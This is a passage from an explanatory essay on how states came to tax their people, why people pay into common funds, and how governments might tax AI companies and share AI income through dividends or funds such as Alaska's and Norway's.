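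Mayshar and colleagues also used records of government at fifty-year intervals in the territory of 159 present-day countries. In AD 450, states were more common where cereals had a larger advantage over roots. The arrival of new crops after Columbus provided a better test because it changed what the same land could grow. Political hierarchy increased where the new crops raised the advantage of cereals, but not where they only made land more productive. This comparison reduces the risk that some other feature of geography explains the pattern, which the researchers acknowledge in their comparison of societies.

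Hawaii is an exception, because its people depended on taro, a root crop, and Earle now regards the larger Hawaiian chiefdoms as states. Chiefs there did not need a stored harvest, because they controlled the irrigated land, made farmers work the chiefs' plots, and collected pigs, cloth and feathers. The pattern still holds across many societies, but Hawaii shows that a ruler can control land and labour when the crop itself is hard to take.

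*On the Origins of the State* (2020), a study of mining in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, found that how easily a mineral can be hidden also affects where armed groups collect taxes. Coltan, an ore used in electronics, is bulky and hard to hide, but a miner can hide gold in a pocket. Sánchez de la Sierra examined what armed groups did when demand for each mineral rose. An earlier version, *On the Origins of States*, describes how he traced the groups' movements over time by organising surveys of village elders and households in 380 war-torn areas.

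When demand for coltan rose, armed groups settled at the mines, set up illegal customs posts and provided protection. When demand for gold rose, they settled in the villages where people spent their gold income, and there they introduced taxes, sold illegal "mining visas" and created administrations. The results fit Olson's theory closely. People were better off when a militia or the Congolese army settled among them as a stationary bandit than when no armed group did, though this does not mean that they were well governed.

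A follow-up study, *On the Ends of the State* by Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues, examined an international military operation that permanently stopped armed groups from taxing certain villages. The same groups then began to rob those villages violently, as Olson predicted stationary bandits would once they no longer expected to collect taxes.

### Did anyone agree to pay?

The best evidence for a more cooperative beginning comes from ancient Iraq. Its main rivers, the Euphrates and the Tigris, have suddenly changed course six times since 5000 BCE, according to Broadstreet's *The origins of government and the state*. In *The Economic Origins of Government*, Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring (2023) used archaeological records to compare what happened when a river moved away.

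Allen and colleagues found that when a river moved away, states formed, people built canals and communities began to pay tribute. Farmers beside a river could water their fields through private ditches, but after it moved they needed long public canals, which no household could build alone. Governments should appear in such places if they begin as cooperation, but should avoid them if they begin as robbery, because land without water produces little worth stealing. Allen and colleagues conclude that the first governments coordinated the work of extended households.

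Allen and colleagues call these payments tribute, but if households agreed to pay for canals, the payments were closer to a tax or a fee. Archaeological evidence can show that people built canals and made payments, but it is much less informative about whether they consented. One of Olson's rulers might also have built the canals, since water would greatly raise the output of dry land, and he could then have cut off anyone who refused to pay. The study is strong evidence that the need for canals helped to create governments, but weaker evidence that people joined them freely.

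| Study | What changed | What followed | Likely origin of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayshar and colleagues | The advantage of cereals over roots | More political hierarchy | Either force or protection |
| Sánchez de la Sierra | Demand for coltan and gold | Armed groups settled and collected taxes | Force |
| Allen and colleagues | Access to a river | States, canals and tribute | Cooperation |

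All three studies are evidence against the idea that wealth alone produces rulers. Fertile land did not increase hierarchy, gold miners' wealth attracted tax collectors to villages instead of mines, and Iraqi governments formed on land that had just become less productive. Each study also links payment to a useful service, such as guarding grain stores, protecting mines or building canals.

The accounts differ on who acted first. In Congo, armed men imposed taxes on people who were already producing something valuable. Allen and colleagues argue that households in Iraq created a government because they could produce little without one. Mayshar and colleagues do not take sides. In their account, farmers have a reason to want protection because stored grain attracts bandits, and the same grain gives a ruler the means to charge for it.

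The disagreement may come partly from the different settings. The Congolese groups had weapons and could copy the taxes and visas of existing states, whereas the first governments in Iraq had nothing to copy. Iraqi cooperation may also have begun among a few heads of households, and Olson thinks voluntary agreement can work in groups that small. If so, their successors could still have turned agreed payments into tribute once everyone depended on the canals.

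### What a government could take from AI companies

These studies suggest that a government can most easily collect from things that are visible, measurable, storable and hard to move. None of them examined AI, so applying their findings to AI companies is an inference.

| | Can outsiders see it? | Can they measure it? | Does it keep its value? | Can the owner move it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Yes | Fairly well, from electricity meters | The building does, but the chips age quickly | Not once it exists |
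| Chips | At the factory or in a data centre, but not in transit | Yes, by type and number | For a few years | Yes |
| Use of a model | Only through records | Yes, if the records are honest | No, customers use the output at once | The provider can move, but most customers stay |
| Reported profit | Only through accounts | Yes, but companies influence the figures | Yes, as money | Often, on paper |
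| Intellectual property | Rarely | Poorly | Until someone develops something better | Yes, often by contract |

A data centre is large, uses a lot of electricity and, like an irrigated Hawaiian valley, ties its owner to one place. Before building, a company can choose among many places, which helps to explain why US states have offered tax breaks to attract data centres. Once the data centre is built, a government may be tempted to raise the tax because the owner can no longer leave. Companies that expect this will build elsewhere, just as Olson's subjects invest less under a ruler they do not trust.

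Like gold, an advanced chip is small and valuable enough to smuggle. But it earns little until someone installs it in a data centre with a large power supply, which, like coltan, is hard to hide. Tax collectors could therefore look for chips where companies run them. They could also tax the sale, since only a few manufacturers make the most advanced chips.

Using an AI model produces nothing that a government could seize as it could a harvest. But a government can collect where people spend their money, as armed groups did when they taxed gold miners in their villages. The token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose would do this, but the government would need some way to make foreign providers or payment companies cooperate.

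Profit is easy to tax once a company has reported it in the right country, but a multinational can often report it elsewhere, for example by having one subsidiary pay another for the right to use an AI model.

Intellectual property is the hardest to take. If a government seized a copy of a model, the company would still have the original, and the government might lack the staff and hardware to use its copy. Governments have more power over patents and copyrights, which are worth little unless courts enforce them. A company that relies on keeping its model secret depends less on the courts.

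The easiest things to tax are not always the best ones. A tax on hardware discourages investment, but a government that cannot measure profits reliably might still choose one because it can collect the revenue.

Full automation would also weaken one of the reasons Olson's stationary bandit protects his subjects, which is that their work brings him revenue. If machines produced nearly everything, he could live on taxes from data centres, so he would have a strong financial reason to protect the machines but little to protect the people. Unlike him, an elected government would still need votes, which would give it a reason to share the money.

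## Why people pay into a common fund when they could hold back

No tax office can check everyone, so even a powerful government relies on most people to pay without being checked. Yet each person could gain by keeping the money and letting others pay. A fund for sharing AI income would face the same problem, whether its contributors were citizens or companies.

### The free-rider problem

Economists call a benefit a public good if it reaches everyone in a group, including people who did not pay for it. Free riding means enjoying a shared benefit without contributing to it, a problem Olson set out in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

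Suppose a flood wall for a million people costs 10 per person and is worth 20 to each of them. If one person keeps his 10, the wall is about a millionth smaller, which reduces its value to him by 0.00002. He therefore gains by holding back, whatever the others do, but if they all reason this way, nobody builds the wall.

Olson expected small groups to do better, especially if one member had a lot at stake. A factory owner who would lose 15 million in a flood might pay for the 10 million wall alone, even though everyone else would benefit for free. Large groups, he argued, need either compulsion or a private reward for contributors, such as the insurance that some unions and farmers' associations offered only to members. He pointed out that even states with patriotic citizens fund themselves through compulsory taxes rather than donations.

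Free riders are able to pay but hold back, sometimes legally. Tax evasion breaks the law, for example by hiding income, while tax avoidance reduces a tax bill by legal methods. A company that legally reports its profits in a tax haven still free rides on the roads, courts and power lines of the countries where it operates.

If AI companies funded a cash dividend to prevent unrest, the resulting social peace would be a public good for the companies, because a company that paid nothing would benefit as much as the rivals that paid. The dividend itself is not a public good, because a government can pay it to some people and refuse it to others.

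### A game with four players

Economists study free riding with a simple game. Four players each receive 20 units of money and decide privately how many to put into a common project. Each unit in the project pays 0.4 units to every player, including those who gave nothing. A contributed unit therefore returns 1.6 units to the group in total but leaves its giver 0.6 units worse off. The table shows the results when each player gives either everything or nothing.

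| Players who give all 20 | Each giver ends with | Each free rider ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

A giver could always gain 12 by holding back instead. But if all four hold back, they end with 20 each instead of 32.

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) had 112 students play this game for real money. The students played ten rounds of the ordinary game and ten in which they could punish one another. Some stayed in the same group of four, and others joined a new group every round.

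In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each member of their group had given and could then pay to assign punishment points. Each point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10 per cent. One point cost the punisher 1 unit, and ten cost 30. Purely selfish players would never pay to punish anyone, especially someone they would probably never meet again. If all the players were selfish and knew that the others were too, the option to punish would make no difference to what they gave.

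It made a large difference:

| Average contribution out of 20 | No punishment, all rounds | No punishment, last round | Punishment, all rounds | Punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New group every round | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |

When players could not punish each other, 75 per cent of those in groups whose members changed gave nothing in the last round, as did 53 per cent of those in stable groups. When players could punish each other, 82.5 per cent of those in stable groups gave everything. When the game without punishment came first, contributions jumped in the first round that allowed punishment, before anyone had used it, so the threat alone was enough to raise them.

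A small penalty can be enough to deter free riding if several people impose it. Suppose three players each give 20 and the fourth gives nothing. The free rider earns 44, compared with the 32 he would have earned by giving 20 too. If each giver spends 1 unit to take away 10% of that 44, he is left with 30.8, less than he would have had by giving. If only two of them punish him, he keeps 35.2 and is still better off free riding.

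Each giver would therefore prefer that the other two do the punishing, so punishment has its own free-rider problem. The students punished anyway, often harshly. In stable groups, players who gave at least 14 units less than the others' average received an average of 6.8 punishment points, which cost them about two thirds of their earnings for the round. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger at free riders, which makes the threat of punishment believable even when punishers gain nothing materially.

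### People who give if others give

Contributions in the ordinary game usually start fairly high and then fall. To find out why, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001, *Are people conditionally cooperative?*) asked 44 students how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three players. In each group, one randomly chosen student's answers determined what that student actually paid.

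Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Only four students matched the others exactly, and most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others did. About 30 per cent of the students gave nothing whatever the others did. Another 14 per cent roughly matched the others up to about 10 units and then gave less as the others gave more. The remaining few followed no clear pattern.

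A simple example shows how this can make contributions collapse. Suppose a group has one free rider, who gives nothing, and three players who each give 90 per cent of what the other members gave on average in the previous round. The three start by giving 20. Each then sees an average of 13.3 among the others and gives 12. Their next contributions are 7.2, 4.3 and 2.6. Without the free rider, they would still be giving about 13 in that last round.

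Even that group would slowly give less, because everybody wants to give a little less than the others. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) later identified this preference as the main cause of the decline.

Conditional cooperators need assurance that others will pay. One way to provide it is to cancel all contributions unless everyone contributes. In the four-player game, each player would then get 32 if everyone contributed and 20 if anyone refused, so even a selfish player would give. The windfall clause in Bova and colleagues' model works this way, but under such a rule one player who refuses to contribute can deny everyone the benefit.

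### Choosing a group that can punish

People who give under threat of punishment might still prefer to live without it. In 2006 Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested this by letting 84 students choose between two groups in each of 30 rounds. Members of one group could reward or punish each other at their own expense, and members of the other could do neither. Both groups played a version of the game in which contributions to the project were multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group's members.

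Most students avoided the group with sanctions at first. But Giberson's *Punish or Perish?* quotes the researchers' finding that the population eventually moved to it and cooperated strongly. By the last round, 93 per cent of the students had chosen it. They gave an average of 19.3 units out of 20, compared with 3.2 in the other group, and earned 51.4 against 41.9. The most they could have earned was 52, if everyone had given everything and spent nothing on sanctions.

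In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European countries. The results met all their criteria for a successful replication in five of the seven laboratories. In Zurich, 97 per cent of players ended in the group with sanctions, compared with only 64 per cent in Oxford, where those players earned barely more than the others. The pandemic forced the researchers to cancel sessions in New York, Santiago and Abu Dhabi, so the result may not hold outside Europe.

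The students could see which group did better before accepting sanctions, and could switch groups at no cost. A company deciding whether to support a compulsory tax on AI would have to judge the benefits before seeing them, and could not easily leave afterwards.

### What student games can show about companies

The students played for small sums. Fehr and Gächter's students earned about $34 on average, including $12.50 for showing up, and Fischbacher and colleagues' students earned about $21. They also acted alone and anonymously, whereas a company's directors answer to shareholders and could not easily justify giving away billions out of anger at a rival's selfishness.

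The returns from contributing differ even more than the amounts involved. A student got back 0.4 of every unit she gave. Giving 20 units therefore left her 12 units worse off, so a penalty of just over 12 is enough to make a selfish student give them. A company that paid money to the general public would get back very little, unless the payment prevented unrest or harsher laws. If the company got nothing back, the penalty would have to exceed the whole contribution.

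Companies also have weaker ways to punish each other than the students did. Any student could cut another's earnings by 10 per cent by paying 1 unit, but no AI company can fine a rival, and an agreement to boycott one might break competition law. A government, which can impose fines, would usually have to do the punishing.

The games are more useful for predicting whether contributions will rise or fall than for predicting by how much. If several AI companies pledged money and one openly failed to pay, the others would have a reason to give less, as the students did. But we can't infer from the students' behaviour how quickly the companies would cut their contributions, or how large a penalty would prevent it.

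### Tax evasion as a gamble

In 1972 the economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo described tax evasion as a gamble. A taxpayer decides how much income to declare. If nobody audits her, she keeps the tax on whatever she hid, and if somebody does, she pays a penalty larger than that tax.

Suppose the tax rate is 30 per cent, and anyone caught in an audit pays the missing tax plus a fine of the same amount. Hiding a dollar of income saves a taxpayer 30 cents if she isn't caught and costs her an extra 30 cents if she is. On average, she gains by hiding it as long as the chance of an audit is below 50 per cent.

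Dislike of risk makes her more careful. If her income is 100 and her satisfaction is the logarithm of what she has left, she will hide all her income when the chance of an audit is below about 29 per cent, half at 39 per cent, and none at 50 per cent or more. Tax offices usually audit a far smaller share of people than that, so the model seems to predict that almost everyone will cheat. Yet in rich countries most people declare most of their income.

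People may pay their taxes because they are honest, or because they have few chances to cheat when employers and banks report their income to the tax office. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) worked with the Danish tax authorities to compare these explanations in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*. The authorities thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers and left the other half unaudited. The next year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

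The audits found almost no evasion on income that someone else had reported, but roughly 40 per cent evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Total evasion was modest because most Danish income is reported by someone other than the taxpayer.

This does not refute the gambling model, because the chance that matters is the chance of being caught. An employee whose salary the tax office already has on record is almost certain to be caught if she leaves it off her return, even if nobody ever audits her.

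The random audits and letters led people to declare more of the income that only they reported, and had no effect on income that others reported. This is consistent with the comparison between types of income, which could be misleading on its own because people who want to cheat may choose work that lets them.

The Danish evidence suggests collecting information about AI companies from someone other than the companies themselves. A chipmaker can report who bought its chips, and under Irwin and colleagues' proposal, cloud companies would check the AI providers' token counts. A business customer that wants a refund of value-added tax has a reason to report what it paid.

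Such reports are less reliable when the two sides have the same interests. A cloud company that owns part of an AI developer may gain from the developer's lower tax bill. When one subsidiary pays another to use a model, both sides belong to the same taxpayer, so one report is not an independent check on the other.

### Quasi-voluntary compliance

Most states rely on both goodwill and force to collect taxes, because they could not afford to force everyone to pay and few could survive on goodwill alone. The political scientist Margaret Levi called this quasi-voluntary compliance in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988). In her account, people pay willingly because others pay and the government delivers what it promised, but the government also punishes those who do not pay.

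Enforcement and willingness to pay support each other. Suppose that out of 100 taxpayers, 20 always pay, 50 pay if they expect at least 80 people to pay, and 30 pay only when an inspector makes them. Without inspectors, at most 70 would pay, so the 50 conditional payers would stop, leaving only 20. If inspectors make ten of the unwilling taxpayers pay, the total reaches 80 and the 50 conditional payers continue to pay willingly.

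The conditional payers in this example resemble Fischbacher and colleagues' conditional cooperators, and the inspectors serve the same function as Fehr and Gächter's punishers. In Levi's account, willingness to pay also depends on the government's conduct. If officials steal the money, or the promised schools never open, people who were ready to pay may stop even though their neighbours still pay.

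Quasi-voluntary compliance differs from tribute because taxpayers expect something in return, and from a gift because they face a penalty if they refuse. It also differs from mere obedience because it involves some willingness to pay. Someone who pays only because her employer deducts the tax may not be willing at all, and the Danish results cannot show whether she is.

A tax on AI companies could draw on the same combination. If its competitors also paid, a company willing to pay on that condition would not be at a disadvantage to them. It would have good reason to demand strict enforcement against the others and to object if one of them received an exemption.

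### Taxes in exchange for a voice

Taxpayers can bargain with a government that depends on their willingness to pay. Many historians and political scientists use this to explain the growth of representative government in Europe. Wars became more expensive, rulers needed more tax, and taxpayers resisted until rulers gave them services and a say in decisions. Taxpayers have a stronger position when they can hide or move their wealth, because a ruler then gains more from their cooperation.

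The history is hard to test because rulers did not choose at random whom to tax. Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* studies a case in which a government did. In 2016 the provincial government in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, started its first citywide campaign to collect property tax, and it chose at random which of the city's 356 neighbourhoods tax collectors would visit. The collectors went door to door, registered owners, wrote a tax number on each house and asked for payment. In the other neighbourhoods, owners were supposed to pay at the tax ministry, and almost none did.

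The campaign raised the proportion of owners who paid from 0.1 to 11.6 per cent. Weigel then measured whether residents tried to influence the government by attending a public meeting with officials or delivering an evaluation of the government to a box in the city centre. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in travel and time. Participation was 5 percentage points higher in the neighbourhoods that collectors visited, a 31 per cent increase. The measurements took place an average of eight months after the tax visits, and the effect showed no sign of fading.

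Residents also came to think that the government collected more money, wasted less of it and had a greater duty to provide services. Some may have participated because the campaign convinced them that the government was capable. But most comments at the meetings were demands for better services or more inclusive politics in exchange for paying tax in future. One resident complained that the government did nothing about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?"

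People who had paid were no more likely to participate than registered owners who had not. This fits bargaining better than a sense of entitlement from having paid, because people who have not yet paid can still threaten to refuse. Bargaining is not the whole explanation, though, since some people participated after paying.

The experiment measured what citizens demanded but does not show that they got it. It also studied people encountering tax collectors for the first time, and ICTD, a research centre on taxation in lower-income countries, notes that the effect might wear off as people become used to paying. The results do not establish that people in an established democracy would stop demanding a voice if the government stopped taxing them.

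Richard Blanton and Lane Fargher looked for the same bargain on a much larger scale in *Collective Action in the Formation of Pre-Modern States* (2008). They compared thirty premodern states and scored how far each provided public goods, controlled its officials and held its rulers to account. States that relied on taxes from their own people generally scored higher than states whose rulers drew their income from royal estates, control of trade or other sources of their own.

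This challenges the idea that accountable government is a recent European invention. It is weaker evidence that relying on taxpayers causes better government, because good government may also make people more willing to pay. The scores also depend on judgements about old and uneven records. But together with the results from Kananga, they make it plausible that needing taxpayers can lead a ruler to treat them better.

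### Does oil money weaken democracy?

States that live mainly on income from oil or other resources, which political scientists call rentier states, have less need for taxpayers. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. He suggested that their governments could keep taxes low, buy support and pay for stronger security forces. Oil wealth might also make a country richer without the changes in education and work that usually encourage people to demand a say in government.

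Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that countries with oil differ from others in many other ways, and may have been undemocratic long before anyone drilled there. Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods, in some cases back to 1800, and found no general tendency for a country to become less democratic as it earned more from oil.

Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that combining such different periods hid a change. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry and received far more of the money. Andersen and Ross found that oil did hinder democracy after about 1980. Their finding helps explain the disagreement, although a pattern that appears only in recent decades rests on less evidence.

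Who threatens the ruler also matters. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned about $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and the same autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that such differences arise because rulers who feared an uprising spent money on the population to prevent one.

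A ruler with oil income can neglect his people, but he may still have reasons other than tax revenue to look after them. Oman's record alone shows that Irwin and colleagues oversimplify when they describe most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty because their governments do not depend on taxing them.

### A state that lives on AI companies

Many proposals for sharing AI income would have governments collect money from a few companies and pay it to everyone else. Two works from 2025 argue that a government in this position might stop caring about the people it was supposed to pay. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI income to oil. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds that AI could also replace the officials and soldiers on whom governments depend. Together, their argument has six premises:

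1. AI takes over most work, so wages and the taxes on them shrink.
2. Governments replace the lost revenue with taxes on AI companies and on businesses that use AI.
3. Governments provide schools, infrastructure and fair courts because productive citizens pay more tax, and because citizens can threaten a government's hold on power.
4. Once citizens produce little, educating and supporting them no longer brings in revenue.
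5. AI also replaces soldiers, police and officials, who can now refuse orders, and helps the state to detect and stop protests early.
6. Elections may continue, but they matter less as politicians rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and carry them out.

If all six are true, citizens will depend on the goodwill of people who no longer need them. Drago and Laine think this would be worse than the problem with oil, because oil runs out and its owners have a reason to develop other industries. Extracting it also takes some human workers, and governing an oil state takes many more.

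The first two premises follow from full automation if governments continue to raise substantial taxes. In 2022, company taxes supplied only 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Drago and Laine compare this with oil's share of government revenue, which is about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. A rise in the company tax share towards those levels would be an early sign that their argument was correct.

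Taxing consumption instead would not necessarily restore citizens' bargaining power. Suppose a woman with no other income receives 100 from the government and pays 20 of it back in tax when she spends it. If she refused to pay the tax, the government could send her 80, so refusing would give her no leverage. Someone who lived on income from her own property would be in a stronger position, because the government could not recover the unpaid tax by cutting a payment.

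The owners of the AI companies would have the bargaining power. A government that got most of its money from five companies would have good reason to listen to their owners, just as European governments that depended on taxes had reason to listen to taxpayers. How much the owners could demand would depend on what they could take elsewhere, such as the next data centre.

### Votes, institutions and force

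The most obvious objection is that an elected government needs votes whether or not the voters pay tax, and a party that promised to stop their payments would lose to one that promised to continue them. Rich countries already support the elderly, as Trammell and Ho note. Pensioners are an imperfect comparison, because they paid tax earlier in life and today's workers expect to become pensioners themselves. But their political strength shows that people can influence elections without being productive.

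Norway is the usual example of a democracy that handled resource wealth well. Drago and Laine put its fund at more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. They also cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries with fairly strong democracies avoided this decline. On this evidence, it matters that Norway had a stable democracy and an honest bureaucracy before it had oil. Today's rich democracies would likewise have both before they had large AI revenues.

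Norway still needs human workers, though, and most of its revenue comes from sources other than oil. Its soldiers and officials are citizens with families, and can refuse to act against other citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that this dependence on human cooperation may matter more than elections in keeping governments responsive. If machines did all of that work, a leader could ignore an election result without persuading an army to support him.

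No oil state has been in that position, so the evidence on oil cannot tell us whether votes would be enough. It does show that a government's source of revenue is only part of the explanation. Oman's ruler spent money on his people because he had reason to fear them. Drago and Laine reply that an autocrat with advanced AI could detect nearly all serious threats, and that a ruler who had bought off his people could always return to repression. The argument therefore depends more on its last two premises than the comparison with oil suggests. A country that kept human control over its army, police and courts could rely on AI companies for revenue with much less danger.

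Competition between countries could still put pressure on an otherwise secure democracy. Drago and Laine warn that a state paying a universal basic income out of taxes on AI could fall behind its rivals. Suppose one country gives 10 per cent of its output to people who do no work and a rival of the same size gives them nothing. The rival has 11 per cent more left for data centres and weapons, and its advantage could grow each year if it invests the difference. Sharing is therefore a disadvantage, though a country with better policies or richer allies might still stay ahead.

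Irwin and colleagues conclude that governments should pass a token tax before they lose the incentive to do so. Acting early makes sense because most people still have jobs, pay taxes and hold real political power. But the tax would not solve the problem the paper describes, since it would make the government more dependent on AI companies. The law would also need to protect what citizens receive, and a later government could repeal it if voters had lost the power to stop it.

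The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho, who studies how AI could affect democracy, recommends competition policy and changes to political institutions. Competition would reduce economic rent and make a government less dependent on any one company, since the government might tax fifty companies instead of five. But competition would not restore the bargaining power citizens had as workers, so they would still need courts, elections and security forces that no company or leader could control alone.

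## Paying the money out: dividends, personal capital and public spending

A government that has collected money from AI companies can pay everyone the same amount in cash, put capital in each person's name, spend the money on public services, or save it for later. Suppose a fund earns $1,000 a year for each citizen. It could send each person a cheque for $1,000, add $1,000 of shares to their personal account, or pay for hospitals. If it instead reinvested one year's $1,000 at 4 per cent, it would have another $40 per person to spend in every later year.

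Cash lets people buy what they most need, but an equal payment of $1,000 does little for someone who needs a $100,000 operation. A public health service can treat that person because most people don't need the operation. Trammell and Ho describe a more ambitious version, universal basic services, in which the government would also cover food and housing, which even Norway and Sweden don't do. Saving the money benefits people in later years, but it doesn't help somebody who lost their job this month and needs support now.

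### Basic income and basic capital

A universal basic income is paid without conditions, unlike unemployment benefit, which stops when the recipient finds work. No country has permanently adopted one, according to Growiec and colleagues. Universal basic capital would give everyone a stake in capital instead of cash. In one proposal they describe, large companies would have to hand part of their market value to a public fund, which would issue an equal "supershare" to each citizen.

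A fixed basic income falls behind average income as the economy grows. If the payment starts at 20 per cent of the average income and the average grows by 10 per cent a year, it will be only 3 per cent of the average after 20 years. A stake in capital keeps pace with growth, and so would a cash payment set as a percentage of capital income.

Basic capital also changes who owns the economy's assets, whereas a basic income does not, even when a tax on capital pays for it. Growiec and colleagues give the extreme case of a government that takes all capital income and shares it equally. Everyone would receive as much as they would under equal ownership, but a few people would still own the machines and have good reason to hide income or move capital abroad. Growiec and colleagues therefore expect basic capital to work better, though they call this prediction speculative.

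As with shares of computing power, the advantage would not last if people could trade their stakes. In 1992, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold them cheaply for cash, and company managers and a small number of investors built up large holdings. A ban on sales prevents this, but it also stops people from using the capital in an emergency or to start a business.

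### Does an equal payment reduce inequality?

Growiec and colleagues write that a basic income alone is "neutral for inequality", because adding the same amount to every income leaves the variance unchanged. Variance measures how far incomes spread around their average. If two people with incomes of 10 and 90 each receive 50, they end up with 60 and 140. The gap is still 80, but the richer person now has about 2.3 times as much as the poorer one, down from nine times.

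The claim is correct for the gap but not for the measure that Growiec and colleagues use in the rest of their paper. That measure divides each income by the average before calculating the variance, so doubling every income does not count as a rise in inequality. In the example, this measure falls from 0.64 to 0.16. The Gini coefficient halves, from 0.4 to 0.2, although Growiec and colleagues say it would change slightly.

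The example also assumes that nobody has to provide the money. In the next table, the same two people each receive 20, which costs 40 in total.

| Who pays the 40 | Poorer person ends with | Richer person ends with | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreigners, for example by buying oil | 30 | 110 | 80 | 3.7 |
| Both people, 20 each | 10 | 90 | 80 | 9 |
| Both people, through a 40% income tax | 26 | 74 | 48 | 2.8 |
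| The richer person, through a tax on capital | 30 | 70 | 40 | 2.3 |

An equal payment to everyone reduces relative inequality unless people pay for it in equal amounts. If the government funded the payment by cutting services worth the same amount to each person, everyone would be left where they started. The effect of a tax on inequality also depends on how the government spends the proceeds. Growiec and colleagues find that a capital tax would increase inequality if the government used the proceeds to subsidise AI.

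### Alaska's dividend and the state budget

Alaska has the longest-running equal payment from a public fund. Since 1976 its constitution has required the state to deposit at least a quarter of its oil and mineral royalties, which companies pay for what they extract from state land, in the Alaska Permanent Fund. The remaining royalties and oil taxes can go straight into the budget. The legislature can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal.

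The Alaska Permanent Fund earned $114.5 billion in its first five decades, and the state distributed $51.4 billion of that through dividends and public services, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Releases the 2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026). By July 2026 the fund held $91 billion (Schena, *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, 2026).

Alaska has paid its residents, including children, a yearly dividend from its Permanent Fund since 1982. For decades the state followed a formula that shared out about half of the fund's average income over five years. In 2016, after oil prices collapsed, the governor vetoed roughly half of the money for dividends. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that dividends must compete for funding in each year's budget. Lawmakers have effectively chosen the amount since then.

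The dividend has ranged from $331 in 1984 to $3,284 in 2022, when it included help with energy costs. It fell to $1,312 the next year (Juneau Empire, *This year’s official Permanent Fund dividend*). The 2026 payment is $1,200, of which $200 is energy relief (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*). The other $1,000 matches the 2025 dividend, which was the lowest ever after inflation, according to Sabbatini's *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*. The first dividend was also $1,000, when prices were less than a third of today's.

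The dividend has shrunk because the state now relies on the same money to pay for services. Each year the state may withdraw 5 per cent of the fund's average value over five years, a rule much like the one in the Sanders bill. This withdrawal supplies more than 60 per cent of the revenue that lawmakers can spend as they choose (Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, 2026). If the average value is $80 billion, the state can withdraw $4 billion, or about $5,800 per dividend recipient, so a $1,000 dividend pays out roughly a sixth of the withdrawal.

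Alaska's governor proposed a dividend of about $3,900 for 2025, but lawmakers approved $1,000, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The smaller dividend was expected to cost $685 million. Only the education department, at $1.4 billion, and the health department, at $1.1 billion, cost more, according to Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The governor's proposal would have cost about $2.7 billion, more than the two departments combined. Since 2020, lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years, according to the same Juneau Empire article.

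Cutting the dividend to pay for services works like an equal charge on every resident. A $1,000 cut takes 5% of a $20,000 income but only 0.5% of a $200,000 income. Alaska has no state income tax, which would take more from the richer person. Fortune (2025) reported that some residents spend the dividend on holidays, while others need it for groceries and heating, both of which are expensive in the state.

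Alaska's payment is equal and regular, but it is much too small to live on. It is not universal basic capital, because residents own no part of the fund and lose the dividend if they move away. Their right to the dividend is also weak, because a majority of lawmakers can cut it in any budget. The fund's principal is better protected, since lawmakers can't spend it unless voters amend the constitution.

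### Why Norway pays no dividend

Norway puts the government's net income from oil and gas into its Government Pension Fund Global. By the end of 2025 the fund held roughly $2 trillion, or about $350,000 for each Norwegian. It invests only abroad, partly so that large inflows of oil money don't push up prices and wages at home and make Norway's other exports too expensive.

Norway's fund sends money to the national budget, and parliament decides how to use it. Under a 2001 guideline, governments should spend no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, averaged over good and bad years. They first estimated that return at 4 per cent, then lowered the estimate to 3 per cent in 2017. Three per cent of a $2 trillion fund is $60 billion, enough to pay every Norwegian about $10,700 a year.

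Norway uses this income for public services, pensions and lower taxes, and keeps the principal for people who will live after the oil has run out. It pays no dividend. The risk of inflation is a good reason to limit total spending. It is a much weaker reason to choose services over cash payments to households, though people sometimes cite it as one, because $60 billion spent on salaries for teachers and nurses also enters the Norwegian economy.

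Saving makes less sense for AI income than for oil income. Norway saves because its oil will run out, whereas income from AI might keep growing and make later generations far richer than people today. The better reason to save early would be to have a fund in place before wages fall. If the AI boom turned out to be temporary, Norway's reason would apply too.

### How Nauru lost its fund

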